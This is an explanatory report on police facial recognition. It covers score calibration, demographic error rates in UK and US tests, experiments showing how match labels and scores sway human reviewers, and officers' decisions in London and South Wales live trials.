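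How police report errors can make a system look better or worse. Bot Mutiny describes a five-month trial in Western Australia in which cameras checked about 1.38 million faces. Police made 122 arrests, and nine alerts were wrong. The campaign group Civil Liberties Australia disputes how police calculated their error rate. Nine errors is about one for every 153,000 faces. If each arrest followed a separate correct alert, and there were no other correct alerts, about 7% of alerts were wrong. The second figure is more relevant to someone officers have just stopped.

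### Turning a score into a likelihood ratio

The 900,000 above treats every score over the threshold alike, although a score far above it is stronger evidence than one that barely clears it. Forensic scientists can calculate a ratio for the particular score instead:

1. They collect many pairs of images whose identities they know, some showing one person and some showing two. The images should resemble those in the case.
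2. They run all the pairs through the same version of the software.
3. They work out how common the score is in each group, usually by fitting a smooth curve to the results.
4. They divide how common it is among same-person pairs by how common it is among different-person pairs.
5. They test the method on new pairs. If it is well calibrated, a ratio of 10,000 turns up 10,000 times as often among same-person pairs as among the others.

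Suppose the score in a case is 0.82. Scores close to that occur in 300 of 10,000 same-person pairs (3%) and 300 of 100 million different-person pairs (0.0003%). The likelihood ratio is the first rate divided by the second, or 10,000. For the man who was one of 100 possible culprits, this gives odds of about 100 to 1 that he is the culprit.

High scores between strangers are rare, so estimating how rare requires an enormous number of pairs. With only a few thousand pairs, the scientist has to extend the curve beyond the data, and the ratio then depends heavily on the shape of the curve.

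A poor probe image can make the calibration unreliable. The National Physical Laboratory warns that image quality can shift the scores of both same-person and different-person pairs. Suppose the 0.82 came from a blurred still, but the scientists had calibrated the software on sharp portraits. With stills like this one, perhaps only 0.5% of same-person pairs and 0.003% of different-person pairs score about 0.82, because blur hides the details that distinguish people. The true ratio is then about 170, and the odds that the man is the person in the still fall from 100 to 1 to less than 2 to 1, although the score in the file is unchanged.

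A ratio calculated from random strangers will be too high if the real alternative is a lookalike, such as the suspect's brother. In Shaun Thompson's case, the man on the watchlist was his brother. The laboratory's volunteers included a pair of identical twins. The software never misidentified one as the other, but a photograph of one twin compared with a photograph of the other scored as high as two photographs of the same person normally do. To calculate the ratio, scientists need at least to use pairs of different people of the same sex, ethnicity and approximate age.

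Large galleries also fill candidate lists with unrelated people who happen to look like the person in the search image. The low prior odds account for this when somebody interprets the score, but not when an officer then compares the faces and reports a strong resemblance. To measure how much the officer's opinion adds, researchers would have to test officers on strangers the software had already scored highly.

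A lawyer who finds only "93%" in a file cannot do any of these calculations. She would need the full record of the search, the size of the gallery, and test results for images of similar quality.

### Accuracy in American tests

Companies submit their face recognition programs to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology for testing. According to the Federation of American Scientists' summary of the results, the best program in 2025 compared new mugshots with 1.6 million stored ones. At a threshold that returned a wrong person in 0.3% of searches, it missed the right person about once in 2,000.

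This is far better than the software in the example. If the risk of a false match in each comparison stayed the same, searching a gallery of 10 million would produce about 0.02 innocent candidates per search. With a 50% chance that the culprit was in the gallery, a candidate would have about a 96% chance of being the culprit, compared with 4% in the example. With the best current software and a mugshot as the probe image, a search of millions therefore need not return mostly strangers.

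Police rarely have a mugshot of an unknown offender. When NIST used pictures from a kiosk as probes and visa photographs as the gallery, the miss rate of a leading program rose from about 1 in 500 to 1 in 30. Surveillance footage is usually taken in less controlled conditions than kiosk pictures. The Federation says poor images can produce many orders of magnitude more errors than controlled ones. However, accuracy on surveillance footage is hard to measure because nobody has a large collection of it with known identities.

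False match rates also differ greatly between groups. For the best program in March 2025, the rate ranged from about 1 in 15,000 for Eastern European men aged 35 to 50 to about 1 in 50 for West African women over 65. If the program nearly always recognised people in both groups, a match would have a likelihood ratio of about 15,000 for the men and only 50 for the women. These are the extremes, and estimates for such narrow groups are unreliable. Averaged over the ten best programs, the rate for all West Africans was about 23 times that for Eastern Europeans. Brendan Klare, chief scientist at a leading face recognition company, told the Federation that the difference between racial groups in practice is closer to a factor of 1.5.

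### The dispute over the Police National Database

The British laboratory found similar differences in the program police were using. The table shows how often a search returned a wrong person when the right person was not in the gallery.

| Person in the probe image | At a threshold of 0.80 | At a threshold of 0.85 |
|---|---|---|
| Black women | 9.9% | 1.2% |
| Asian men | 5.3% | 0.4% |
| Asian women | 3.0% | 0.0% |
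| Black men | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| White women | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| White men | 0.0% | 0.0% |

A small rise in the threshold removed most of the false matches in every group that had them. A threshold of 0.90 removed them all, but the program then missed more of the people who were in the gallery. It found 98% of the Asian people, 91% of the white people and 87% of the black people.

Police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024, according to documents seen by Wilding and Boffey (*UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*). The National Police Chiefs' Council ordered a higher threshold, and the share of searches returning a potential match fell from 56% to 14%. Forces complained about getting fewer leads, and the following month the council reversed its decision.

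Ministers first learned of the bias in October 2024, according to a parliamentary answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Police*. The public learned of it more than a year later, when the government published the test results in December 2025. The data protection regulator, the ICO, had heard only a week before publication, which its deputy commissioner called "disappointing" in the *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025). Several leads at the Association of Police and Crime Commissioners complained in a statement (APCC, 2025) that police had deployed the software without adequate safeguards.

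The forces argued, reasonably, that a candidate is only a lead, which a trained user and an investigator should both check. Checking a wrong one may take a few minutes, whereas a missed rapist may attack somebody else. But this argument relies on people to reject the lookalikes, and the specialist examiners tested on candidate lists were wrong about 30% of the time. Pete Fussey, who once reviewed the Metropolitan Police's use of the technology, asked whether it is useful only to people who accept its racial and gender biases.

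The fall from 56% to 14% counts right and wrong leads together, so it does not show how many of the lost leads were right. In the laboratory's test, raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.90 lost only about 7% of the right candidates. If police pictures gave similar results, most of the lost leads would have pointed to the wrong people. But the test included no surveillance footage, and even the right person often scores low when the still is poor, so forces probably also lost many good leads.

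The Home Office and the police chiefs refused to tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold police now use. But the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the test reports a 99% success rate for people in the gallery at the setting police use. The test reached 99% only at thresholds of about 0.80 or lower, where the differences between groups are large. The Home Office says the bias occurs "in a limited set of circumstances", but those circumstances appear to include the normal setting.

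The real gallery, with some 19 million images, is also about 100 times the size of the test gallery. If every extra image carried the same risk, a threshold of 0.80 would return nearly three wrong people per search on average, instead of about 0.03. This estimate is crude because the laboratory's gallery had equal numbers of Asian, black and white people, while real custody galleries contain a larger share of white men, whom the software confuses less.

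False matches also depend on who appears in the probe images. When the laboratory weighted its results to match arrest figures, black women were about 1% of the people counted in those figures but 9% of the wrong top candidates at a threshold of 0.70. Higher thresholds reduced the number of false matches for every group but made the relative imbalance between groups worse. A force that reported only the ratio between groups could therefore make a safer setting look less fair.

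According to the police chiefs' documents, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches by November 2025. In *Facial recognition error prompts police to arrest Asian man for burglary*, Wilding and Booth have since described one such arrest, of a software engineer accused of a burglary in a city he had never visited.

The laboratory tested a 2020 version of the program, and Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* points out that Cognitec has updated it several times since. The government has bought a replacement from another company, Idemia. A separate Home Office *Summary* (2025) reports that the replacement has accurate settings at which the laboratory found no significant differences between groups. Officials planned to start testing a new algorithm in police work in early 2026. That November, police inspectors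 reported that the software was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities. They also found that some users were searching with blurred pictures or pictures containing several faces.

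## How scores and match labels change human judgement in experiments

A match score may change how alike two faces look to an investigator even if he cannot interpret it. Psychologists test this by showing people scores, rankings or match labels that are random or deliberately wrong, and seeing how their answers change. Some experiments measure overall accuracy, and others measure how often people catch the system's mistakes. Overall accuracy can rise while people catch fewer mistakes, because most people are right more often when they copy software that is usually right.

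### The order and length of a candidate list

*Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* summarises a 2012 study in which Dror and colleagues gave fingerprint examiners shuffled lists of prints from an automated search. The examiners spent more time on whichever print was at the top and declared it a match more often, whether or not it was one.

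The examiners' habit of starting at the top of the list affected their conclusions as well as the order in which they worked. The habit is sensible when software has ranked the list, because the right print is more likely to be at the top. The experiment varied only the order, so it can't show what further effect a score beside each print would have, and its results may not apply to faces. Still, it tested examiners, whereas most of the experiments on faces have tested members of the public.

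The length of the candidate list also affects human judgement. *Optimizing Face-matching with Artificial Intelligence (AI) through Trust Calibration* (Ng, 2024), a doctoral thesis from the University of Glasgow, describes a 2018 experiment in which Heyer and colleagues gave facial reviewers lists of different lengths. Lists of 100 faces led to more false matches, lower confidence and slower answers among both experienced and inexperienced reviewers.

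Longer candidate lists can lead to more false matches partly because they give a reviewer more chances to make one. Suppose a reviewer has a 2% chance of wrongly accepting any one lookalike. The chance of at least one false match is about 18% over 10 lookalikes and about 87% over 100. The risk is lower with real lists, because faces lower down are usually less similar and a reviewer who has picked one person will probably stop. But the settings that determine a list's length can still affect the reviewer's error rate, even if the software hides every score.

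### Shifted criterion and reduced discrimination

A wrong match label could mislead people in two ways. It might distract them from the faces and make them worse at telling a true pair from a pair of lookalikes, which psychologists call reduced discrimination. Or people might see the faces just as clearly but accept a weaker likeness as a match, which is called a shifted criterion.

Suppose an officer silently rates each pair of faces for likeness from 1 to 10, and answers "match" at 6 or above. She gives ten true pairs ratings of 4, 5, 6, 6, 7, 7, 8, 8, 9 and 9, and ten pairs of lookalikes ratings of 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 4, 4, 5, 6 and 7. The table shows what happens if a "same person" label lowers her threshold to 5, and what might happen if the label distracted her instead.

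| Situation | True pairs accepted | Lookalikes accepted | Right answers out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No label | 8 | 2 | 16 |
| Same ratings, lower bar | 9 | 3 | 16 |
| Same bar, less reliable ratings | 7 | 3 | 14 |

A participant who lowers her threshold for accepting a match accepts more true pairs and more lookalikes, and her total number of correct answers doesn't change. If her ratings become less reliable instead, she accepts more lookalikes and misses more true pairs.

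In 2018 Fysh and Bindemann found that wrong labels made people less accurate at matching faces, and suggested that the labels drew attention away from the faces. Howard and colleagues tested that explanation on 376 volunteers in Maryland. They excluded 33 who had failed to match photographs of well-known celebrities, leaving 343.

All the volunteers judged the same 12 difficult pairs on paper, with no time limit. One group saw no labels. The others saw every pair labelled "same person" or "different people", and believed the label came from a computer or from another person. The researchers had assigned the labels themselves so that half were wrong and each pair was labelled "same person" for some volunteers and "different people" for others.

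| Label | True pairs accepted | False pairs accepted | Right answers overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 19% | 75% |
| "Same person" | 72% | 25% | 73% |
| "Different people" | 66% | 17% | 75% |

It seems much more likely that the "same person" label lowered people's threshold for seeing a match than that it distracted them. In Howard and colleagues' experiment, a standard measure of discrimination, on which 0 means guessing, was 1.39 without labels, 1.24 with "same person" and 1.38 with "different people". Those differences could easily be chance, though a small loss of discrimination remains possible. The threshold clearly moved, because the average rating differed by 0.39 of a point between the two labels on a seven-point scale of certainty. This small shift could turn "not sure" into "somewhat certain" for somebody who was already wavering.

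The labels swayed volunteers equally whether they supposedly came from a person or a computer, much as Pearson and colleagues found with real and synthetic faces. Yet volunteers were more likely to say they distrusted other people's identifications (18%) than a computer's (8%).

Parasuraman and Manzey explained automation bias largely by attention, but many of the people they wrote about were doing several tasks at once. Howard's volunteers had 12 pairs to judge and no time limit. A hurried detective could both look less carefully and require less evidence to accept a match.

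A shifted criterion is hard for a reviewer to detect. An officer who accepts a weaker likeness after seeing a match label may still have studied both faces properly and accurately recorded features that match. Her notes would not show that she would have rejected the same likeness before she saw the label.

Most volunteers resisted the wrong labels. If software wrongly labelled 1,000 pairs of strangers "same person", these figures suggest that people would accept 250 of them as matches, compared with 190 if they saw no label. But Howard's team assigned the labels without regard to how alike the faces were, whereas real software makes its false matches on the faces it scores as most alike.

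### Random scores and a supposed criminal past

Only one of these experiments on faces used a candidate list with scores. Stewart and Kukucka recruited 149 American adults online, who believed they were comparing two facial recognition programs. In each of two tasks, participants saw a surveillance picture of a real criminal suspect alongside photos of three candidates, rated how much each candidate looked like the suspect, and picked one or answered "none of them". The researchers had found the candidates by searching the internet for similar faces, so all were presumably innocent and picking any of them was a mistake.

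In one task, the candidates came with match scores of 98, 90 and 84, which were unrelated to their faces. In the other task, one candidate had supposedly committed similar crimes, another had been in prison when this crime took place, and the third had served in the US Coast Guard.

| Detail beside the candidate | Average likeness, from 1 to 7 | Share of those who picked somebody |
|---|---|---|
| Score of 98 | 4.21 | 34.5% |
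| Score of 90 | 3.58 | 31.8% |
| Score of 84 | 3.20 | 33.6% |
| Similar crimes in the past | 3.53 | 51.2% |
| In prison at the time | 3.22 | 26.2% |
| Coast Guard service | 3.14 | 22.6% |

A higher score made a face look more like the suspect's. The researchers had predicted that people would also pick higher-scored faces more often, but they did not. Of the 110 people who picked a face in the score task, 38 chose the one scored 98, 35 the one scored 90 and 37 the one scored 84. The researchers conclude that both kinds of information can influence judgements in ways that increase the risk of serious errors, but for scores, their data show an effect only on how alike the faces looked.

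Scores may still affect identifications despite the even split. With 110 choices, the true share for the man with the score of 98 could plausibly be from about 26% to 43%. All three scores were also high, and someone who considers 84 a strong match has little reason to prefer 98. High scores might also make people more willing to pick someone. About 74% picked someone in the score task, compared with 57% in the other task, but the faces and crimes were different, and no group saw the same faces without scores.

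The faces appeared in random order, but as the researchers describe their method, the first one shown always had the score of 98, the second 90 and the third 84. People may also have rated the first face as more similar simply because it came first, much as the fingerprint examiners favoured the top of a shuffled list.

Many participants may not have noticed the scores, in which case the scores could hardly have affected their choices. At the end they had to say which of six statements about the candidates were true, and only 21 of the 149 made fewer than two mistakes. The researchers had planned to exclude the other 128 but kept them.

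The criminal past had a clearer effect on choices. Of the 84 people who picked somebody in that task, 43 picked the candidate with a criminal past. Another 22 picked the man who could not have committed the crime because he was in prison at the time. Stewart and Kukucka suspect that some of them noticed the word "incarcerated" but not the dates, and took it as a sign of guilt. An investigator skimming a custody record could misread an alibi in the same way.

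The experiment can't establish that a criminal record misleads people more than a score does. The men in the score task were all white and the men in the other task were all black, while 69% of the participants were white. People find faces of another race harder to compare, and bias tends to be stronger when a comparison is hard. The race of the faces could therefore explain the difference in bias between the tasks, or a short story about a man could be more persuasive than a number.

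Other research does support the idea that irrelevant facts affect judgement. Stewart and Kukucka cite a 2009 experiment by Charman and colleagues, in which people playing investigators compared four suspects with a computer-generated likeness of the offender. The participants thought the likeness looked most like whichever suspect two eyewitnesses had supposedly implicated. In 2006 Dror and Charlton told fingerprint examiners that a suspect had confessed or had a verified alibi, and the examiners changed 17% of their own earlier judgements of the same prints.

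### More accurate with help, less accurate than the software

Experiments with random labels can show that labels influence people's judgement, but real software is usually right, so following it usually helps. In *Simulated Automated Facial Recognition Systems as Decision-Aids in Forensic Face Matching Tasks*, Carragher and Hancock (2022) measured how much it helps. In five experiments, British adults judged 84 pairs of faces alone and then another 84, for which some also saw the system's answer on screen. The real software got all 168 pairs right, so the researchers reversed some of its answers to create mistakes. In the first four experiments, they reversed answers for pairs that the software had scored close to its threshold.

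| The system's accuracy | What people knew or saw | Right answers alone | Right answers with help |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97.6% | Its accuracy and its verdict | 75.5% | 83.5% |
| 97.6% | Its accuracy, its verdict and a similarity value | 76.2% | 86.6% |
| 92.9% | Its accuracy and its verdict | 76.6% | 84.0% |
| 92.9% | Its verdict, and that it was right on "most" pairs | 74.3% | 81.2% |
| 54.8% | Its accuracy and its verdict | 73.9% | 73.6% |
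| 54.8% | Its verdict, and that it was right on "most" pairs | 76.0% | 75.0% |
| 90.5%, wrong on easy pairs | Its accuracy and its verdict | 75.3% | 82.9% |
| 90.5%, wrong on hard pairs | Its accuracy and its verdict | 76.5% | 83.1% |

Groups that received no help did not improve in the second half, so practice cannot explain the gains. A poor system did no measurable harm, even when people didn't know how poor it was. They seem to have noticed that many of its answers were wrong.

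The groups helped by the accurate systems would have done better if they had copied the systems' answers. In the first experiment, the system made 2 mistakes in 84 pairs, while the people it helped made about 14. Even if they copied both of its mistakes, they must have wrongly overruled it about 12 times.

People who saw the system's decisions did not reliably catch its mistakes. When the system wrongly labelled two strangers as the same person, accuracy on those pairs was 15 percentage points lower than among people who judged them alone. When it wrongly labelled one person as two people, accuracy was 5 points lower. Those figures come from only four pairs of faces, but the last experiment tested this more thoroughly. One version of the system made its mistakes on pairs that at least 89% of people had judged correctly by themselves. Accuracy on those pairs fell, and the group's overall accuracy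 stayed below the system's 90.5%, although Carragher and Hancock had expected people to correct such obvious errors and beat the system.

Overall accuracy is a poor measure of a human check, as an invented example shows. Suppose software makes 1,000 suggestions, of which 976 are right and 24 are wrong. One officer accepts them all, so she scores 97.6% but catches none of the mistakes. Her colleague catches 20 of the 24 mistakes but also rejects 100 correct suggestions, so he scores 89.6%. She scores higher, although the force would get the same results without her. He would protect more innocent people from false matches but also let more offenders go. To decide whether that trade-off is worthwhile, a force needs to know how often he accepts wrong suggestions and how often he rejects correct ones.

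A 2024 follow-up found the same tension when it compared people by their trust in the system. It tested 160 Americans with a system that was right 95% of the time, and their average accuracy rose from 82% to 91%. Accuracy rose more among the 130 who trusted the system to help them than among the 30 who did not. But on the two pairs that the system got wrong for each person, the trusting group averaged 1.06 right answers and the distrustful group averaged 1.33. Without the system's answer, both groups averaged nearly 1.6 out of two on such pairs.

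Some individuals also differed greatly from the average. Fifteen people got every answer right with help, and they had tended to be good at matching faces without it. Such people would be worth finding and employing, but they made up fewer than one in ten of the sample, and each had only two mistakes to catch.

### Numerical scores and yes/no verdicts

Police software often shows a match score, whereas most of these experiments showed only a verdict. A score could help people decide when to rely on the software, because a pair that scores just above the threshold is more likely to be a false match than one that scores far above it.

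Adding a similarity score has done little to improve accuracy. Carragher and Hancock found no significant difference between people who saw only the verdict and people who also saw a score. The similarity percentage in the German experiments by Kokje and colleagues also did little to improve accuracy.

Mueller, Hancock and colleagues (2024), in *Automated face recognition assists with low-prevalence face identity mismatches*, are more positive about scores. Their participants lived in London and judged 160 pairs of men's faces, chosen to reflect the city's ethnic mix. Only 16 pairs showed different men, because impostors are rare at a passport desk. Everyone judged each pair first without help and then with advice from software that got all 160 right. Fifty-four people saw a score from 0 to 1, with a threshold of 0.5, and another 56 saw only "match" or "mismatch".

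People who saw scores and people who saw only a verdict became more accurate by about the same amount, and nobody reached 100%. Those who saw scores changed their confidence a lot when the score was far from the threshold and only a little when it was close. Those who saw only a verdict changed their confidence by about the same amount for every pair, so they were too sure about the borderline ones.

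People who saw bare verdicts were also more likely to answer "match". This tendency appeared within the first 40 pairs, in the answers they gave before seeing the software's verdict on a pair. This complicates any procedure that relies on officers answering first, because dozens of earlier verdicts may still influence how an officer judges the next face.

The verdicts may not fully explain why people leaned towards "match". Another 111 people judged the same pairs without hearing about any software. Their answers did not differ clearly from the verdict group's, and leaned more towards "match" than those of the people who saw scores. Perhaps people tended to answer "match" anyway, given that nine pairs in ten were true matches, and seeing scores reduced that tendency.

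Mueller and colleagues recommend that users always see the score. Their evidence supports this for checking one passport against one traveller, although the groups took part in separate, consecutive studies and the researchers did not assign people to groups at random. The software made no mistakes, so the experiment could not show whether a score helps people catch one.

Becoming more confident as the score rises will usually help a passport officer, but it could mislead an investigator searching a large gallery, where strangers can score highly.

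Ng tested dissimilarity scores, which are lower when two faces are more alike. In a pilot with 32 students, half judged 40 pairs with these scores and half without. The students who saw scores were right slightly less often, and a measure of discrimination suggested that they were worse at telling true pairs from false ones. This seems to contradict Howard's result, but the evidence is weak. The statistical test appears to have counted the 32 students as 64, and the software would have scored a random true pair as more alike than a random false pair only about 74% of the time.

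In a larger experiment by Ng, 36 people saw "same" or "different" beside every pair, and for half the pairs they also saw a dissimilarity score. Ng counted only the pairs that really did show one person:

| Label | Right answers with a score | Right answers without a score |
|---|---|---|
| Right ("same") | 84.8% | 85.1% |
| Wrong ("different") | 55.2% | 57.0% |

The scores made almost no difference. The large gap between right and wrong labels is harder to interpret, because Ng put the wrong labels on the pairs that the software had scored as least alike. Many people would probably have misjudged those pairs even without a label. Every pair in the table was a true match, so the figures are evidence about the risk of an officer missing an offender, but not about the risk of accusing an innocent person.

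Participants who saw a score in these experiments usually also knew the threshold or saw the verdict, so scores and verdicts differed less than their formats suggest. An investigator who receives only a score, such as "93%", has less information than those participants had.

### Professionals who compare faces

In her last experiment, Ng tested 28 professionals, including 17 facial examiners, 3 facial reviewers and 2 police investigators, alongside 28 novices of similar age and the same mix of men and women. They judged 40 pairs, and half the labels were wrong. Each person answered before seeing the label and could then change the answer.

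| Group | Right answers when the label was right | Right answers when the label was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Professionals | 95.4% | 71.8% |
| Novices | 87.5% | 68.2% |

The professionals were clearly better than the novices when the labels were right. When the labels were wrong, their lead was small enough to be chance. The professionals rated their trust in the advice at an average of 55 out of 100 when it was right and 35 when it was wrong, compared with 72 and 52 for the novices. This lower stated trust seems to have given them little protection, because they wrongly changed their answers nearly as often as the novices did. The rates were 8.8% for professionals and 9.4% for novices on false pairs, and 14.8% and 15.5% on true pairs.

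Anyone who leans towards the label will do better on correctly labelled pairs and worse on the others, so these results don't show that people's discrimination fell. If Howard's figures are split in the same way, people were right on 77.5% of correctly labelled pairs and 70.5% of wrongly labelled ones, although their discrimination had barely changed. In another of Ng's experiments, people who used an unreliable system answered "match" more often, but their discrimination was no worse.

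Ng's gap is much larger than Howard's. Her participants answered once, then saw the label separately and rated how much they trusted it before answering again. This may have made the label harder to ignore.

A 2019 study by van den Eeden and colleagues, which Stewart and Kukucka mention, also gives little reason to think that experience protects people from such influence. Misleading information affected experienced crime scene investigators and students equally when they examined a mock scene. However, facial examiners are usually cautious about declaring a match, which should protect some innocent people even if labels influence the examiners. Ng's sample included only two police investigators, too few to show how detectives would behave.

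### How far the findings apply to police searches

Across the experiments, people shifted their answers towards the advice they were given, and the effect was stronger when the faces were hard to compare. Carragher and Hancock found that labels changed answers more on hard pairs than on easy ones. Mueller and colleagues cite work by Barragan's team in which labels had more influence when the faces were masked. A score or label might therefore affect an investigator looking at a poor still from a shop camera more than it affected volunteers looking at clear portraits.

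The two studies disagree about trust. In the 2024 follow-up, people who trusted the system gained more from it, but Mueller and colleagues found no relation between people's general trust in AI and how far they followed the software. This may be because the studies asked about different things, since trusting one system to match faces is different from approving of AI in general.

The disagreement about scores matters more to the police. Random scores changed how alike two faces looked to participants but not whom they chose, while verdicts clearly changed their answers. The tasks also differed, so these results don't show that scores are harmless and verdicts are not. A verdict directly answered the question participants were asked, whereas a score of 90 beside one of three faces still left them to choose that face, another or none.

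None of these experiments reproduces the situation that leads to a wrongful arrest, in which software returns the closest lookalike for a man whose photo isn't in the gallery.

| Experiment | Who judged the faces | What they compared | Where the wrong advice came from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Howard and colleagues | Volunteers in Maryland | One pair at a time | Researchers made half the labels wrong |
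| Carragher and Hancock | British adults online | One pair at a time | Researchers reversed chosen answers |
| Mueller and colleagues | Londoners online | One pair at a time | There was none |
| Ng's last experiment | 28 professionals and 28 novices | One pair at a time | Researchers made half the labels wrong |
| Stewart and Kukucka | American adults online | Three candidates | Random scores for people who were all innocent |

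The German experiments did use the genuine mistakes of real software, but they too tested people on single pairs.

People and software differ somewhat in which faces they rate as similar. Mueller and colleagues found a correlation of about 0.5 between human and software ratings for true pairs, where 1 would mean perfect agreement. For false pairs it was about 0.4, but with only 16 such pairs, this could have been due to chance. A careful person might therefore spot lookalikes that the software scores too highly. Police would need to know how often this happens with the top few faces from a gallery of millions, which these experiments didn't measure.

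How often the suggestions are right also affects people's judgement. Officers responding to live alerts in London see very few false ones, so they may come to expect a match, like the people in Mueller's experiment. Someone working through a candidate list sees mostly wrong faces and might become more sceptical, or assume that one of the candidates must be right.

Many real users of facial recognition lack formal training, although researchers often warn that volunteers in experiments are less trained than real users. Stewart and Kukucka cite a 2023 report by the US Government Accountability Office, which found that only 5% of FBI agents who used facial recognition had completed formal training. Untrained users at seven federal agencies had run nearly 60,000 searches. Those agents have more practice than volunteers, but practice improves judgement only if people find out when they were wrong.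 An investigator who rejects the right man may never learn of the mistake. If an investigator accepts a lookalike, a witness may then pick the same face from a photo array, which the investigator may take as proof that the match was right.

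## What officers do with matches in real investigations

An officer on the street may have only seconds to judge a match before the person walks away. Sociologists watched police make these decisions during early trials of live facial recognition in London and South Wales. Desk searches of recorded images are harder to observe, and much of what the public knows about them comes from mistaken arrests.

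### Six trials in London

*Independent Report on the London Metropolitan Police Service's Trial of Live Facial Recognition Technology* (Fussey and Murray, 2019) describes the last six of the force's ten trials, held in Stratford, Soho and Romford between June 2018 and February 2019. Operators in a control room, usually a van, were supposed to compare the two images behind each alert. If they found the match credible, they radioed a description to officers nearby, who stopped the person and checked their identity.

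| What happened to the alerts | Number |
|---|---|
| Alerts the researchers could analyse | 42 |
| Officers rejected the match | 16 |
| Officers found the match credible | 26 |
| Officers then lost the person in the crowd | 4 |
| Officers stopped the person and checked their identity | 22 |
| The check showed the wrong person | 14 |
| The check showed the right person | 8 |

Tony Thompson called the system 81% inaccurate in *MPS facial recognition system inaccurate in four out of five cases* (2019), an article in the trade magazine Police Professional. That figure counts all 34 alerts without a confirmed match as mistakes, but nobody checked the identity of the 16 people whose matches officers rejected or the four people they lost. The software was wrong in at least 14 of the 42 cases, or a third, and possibly in as many as 34. The Metropolitan Police attacked the findings, although they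 had declined to respond to a draft.

If all 16 rejected matches were wrong, officers dealt with 30 wrong matches and stopped someone in 14 of those cases (47%). Howard's volunteers accepted only 25% of false pairs labelled "same person", but they had no time limit, whereas officers had to decide before the person walked away.

Officers accepted the first seven alerts they could act on, and six of those were wrong. They first overruled the software midway through the third trial, when it matched a passer-by with a much older woman. After that they rejected alerts more often. They may have learned from the early mistakes, though some later alerts were also easy to reject, including two that matched people of different sexes.

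Every briefing stressed that an alert was never enough to identify somebody, but at one, an officer also described the system as "100% effective" at spotting people on the watchlist.

### The presumption to intervene

Fussey and Murray describe a "presumption to intervene", a tendency to stop the person whenever there was doubt. When the operators in the van disagreed about a match, the practice in London was to stop the person anyway. Operators sometimes radioed a description while still comparing the faces, to avoid losing the person. Officers tried to stop the person each time, even when the operators went on to reject the match.

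Equipment failures made hasty decisions more likely. In Soho, an operator whose radio and tablet had failed chased a man across Leicester Square. Nobody noticed until afterwards that the man on the watchlist had moles and a different eye colour.

In Romford, officers on the street carried phones that received each alert at the same time as the operators in the van. The phones were supposed to provide a second check, but the officers never used them to overrule a decision to stop someone. On at least five occasions, the officers decided themselves to stop someone. Two of those people were on the watchlist. The other three were not, and Fussey and Murray report that the operators in the van had rejected all three matches. One of the three was a 14-year-old boy in school uniform, whom five plainclothes officers surrounded and led by the wrists into a side street.

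Operators in the van also wrongly rejected one of the two correct matches. In Soho, a colleague stopped another correctly matched man just as some operators were beginning to doubt the match because of an apparent age difference. A force that waited for every operator to agree would have stopped fewer innocent people but missed some wanted ones.

The final verdict on an alert could also hide officers' first decision. In two of the four cases where officers lost the person in the crowd, they later concluded that the match was probably wrong. A log containing only that conclusion would make them look more sceptical than they were when they set out to stop the person.

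### South Wales and the effect of high scores

Welsh officers deferred to the software much less than London officers did. Fussey and colleagues compare the London trials with a study of South Wales Police that the force funded. Around the 2017 Champions League final in Cardiff, operators found only 78 of the system's 2,632 alerts credible, or 3%. At the other events in the study they accepted 80 of 268, or 30%, compared with 62% in London.

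The watchlist for the final included poor photographs from several countries, so operators saw many obviously wrong matches. One operator grew visibly frustrated and began to trust the alerts less. When the Welsh teams disagreed about a match, they did not always settle it by stopping the person, which suggests that a force can change the presumption to intervene. The published Welsh figures do not include how many of the accepted matches were right, so they are not evidence that the Welsh officers judged faces better.

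South Wales Police trained operators to ignore the match score and look at the faces. But researchers saw that scores regularly influenced the operators, who often read high ones aloud. In London, a high score swayed several decisions in favour of stopping someone.

It is less clear that the score misled them. Fussey and Murray list the score for each alert in Soho and Romford, where the threshold was 0.55. Sorting the 17 completed stops by score gives this result:

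| Match score | Right person | Wrong person |
|---|---|---|
| 0.55 to 0.60 | 2 | 9 |
| 0.61 and above | 6 | 0 |

Officers who gave weight to a high score were therefore relying on useful information. They acted on six of the seven alerts above 0.60, and on half of the 30 at or below it. The scores may have influenced them, or the officers may have noticed that those faces looked more alike.

The dividing line at 0.60 comes from these 17 stops and might not hold in another 17. Still, a slightly higher threshold could have spared most of the innocent people police stopped, including the schoolboy, whose alert scored 0.56. It would also have missed the two correct matches that scored 0.56.

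### Later figures from the Metropolitan Police

The force now reports far fewer mistakes. The BBC's *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts* reports that the force's live deployments led to 962 arrests between September 2024 and September 2025, and that 10 people triggered false alerts. Police did not stop four of the ten, and they arrested nobody because of a false alert. Parliament's research office reports 2,077 alerts for 2024–25, so about one alert in 200 was false.

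Officers may not have become better at spotting the software's mistakes. They stopped up to six of the ten people it wrongly flagged, compared with 14 of a possible 30 in the earlier trials. These numbers are small, and the recent false matches may have been closer lookalikes. But most of the improvement must come from the software, images and settings, because police now receive so few wrong alerts.

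The same record gives officers good reason to trust an alert, which makes things harder for the rare person it misidentifies. Shaun Thompson had to prove his identity to officers who already doubted the match.

Eight of the ten people were Black. If half the people at risk of a false alert had been Black, chance alone would produce eight or more about 5% of the time. If 30% had been Black, it would do so less than 0.2% of the time. The actual percentage is hard to know because it depends on who was on the watchlists as well as who walked past the cameras.

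Arrest figures are a poor measure of how carefully officers check matches. The campaign group Big Brother Watch (2025) objected that most people flagged that year were not wanted for arrest. A correct match can lead to a pointless stop. One of the eight people correctly identified in the earlier trials was no longer wanted, because the watchlist was out of date. In another case the software flagged the wrong person, but police arrested him because the identity check showed that he was wanted for something else.

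The Metropolitan Police's *Met makes one arrest every 35 minutes during live facial recognition pilot* credits fixed cameras in Croydon with more than 170 arrests between October 2025 and March 2026. Crime in the area fell by 10.5% compared with a year earlier. Neither figure shows how many alerts officers rejected or how often they were right to do so.

Some officers are less enthusiastic about live facial recognition than their forces are. *Policing faces* (Urquhart and Miranda, 2021) draws on interviews with 26 frontline British officers and describes their concerns and scepticism about the technology.

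### Handheld searches

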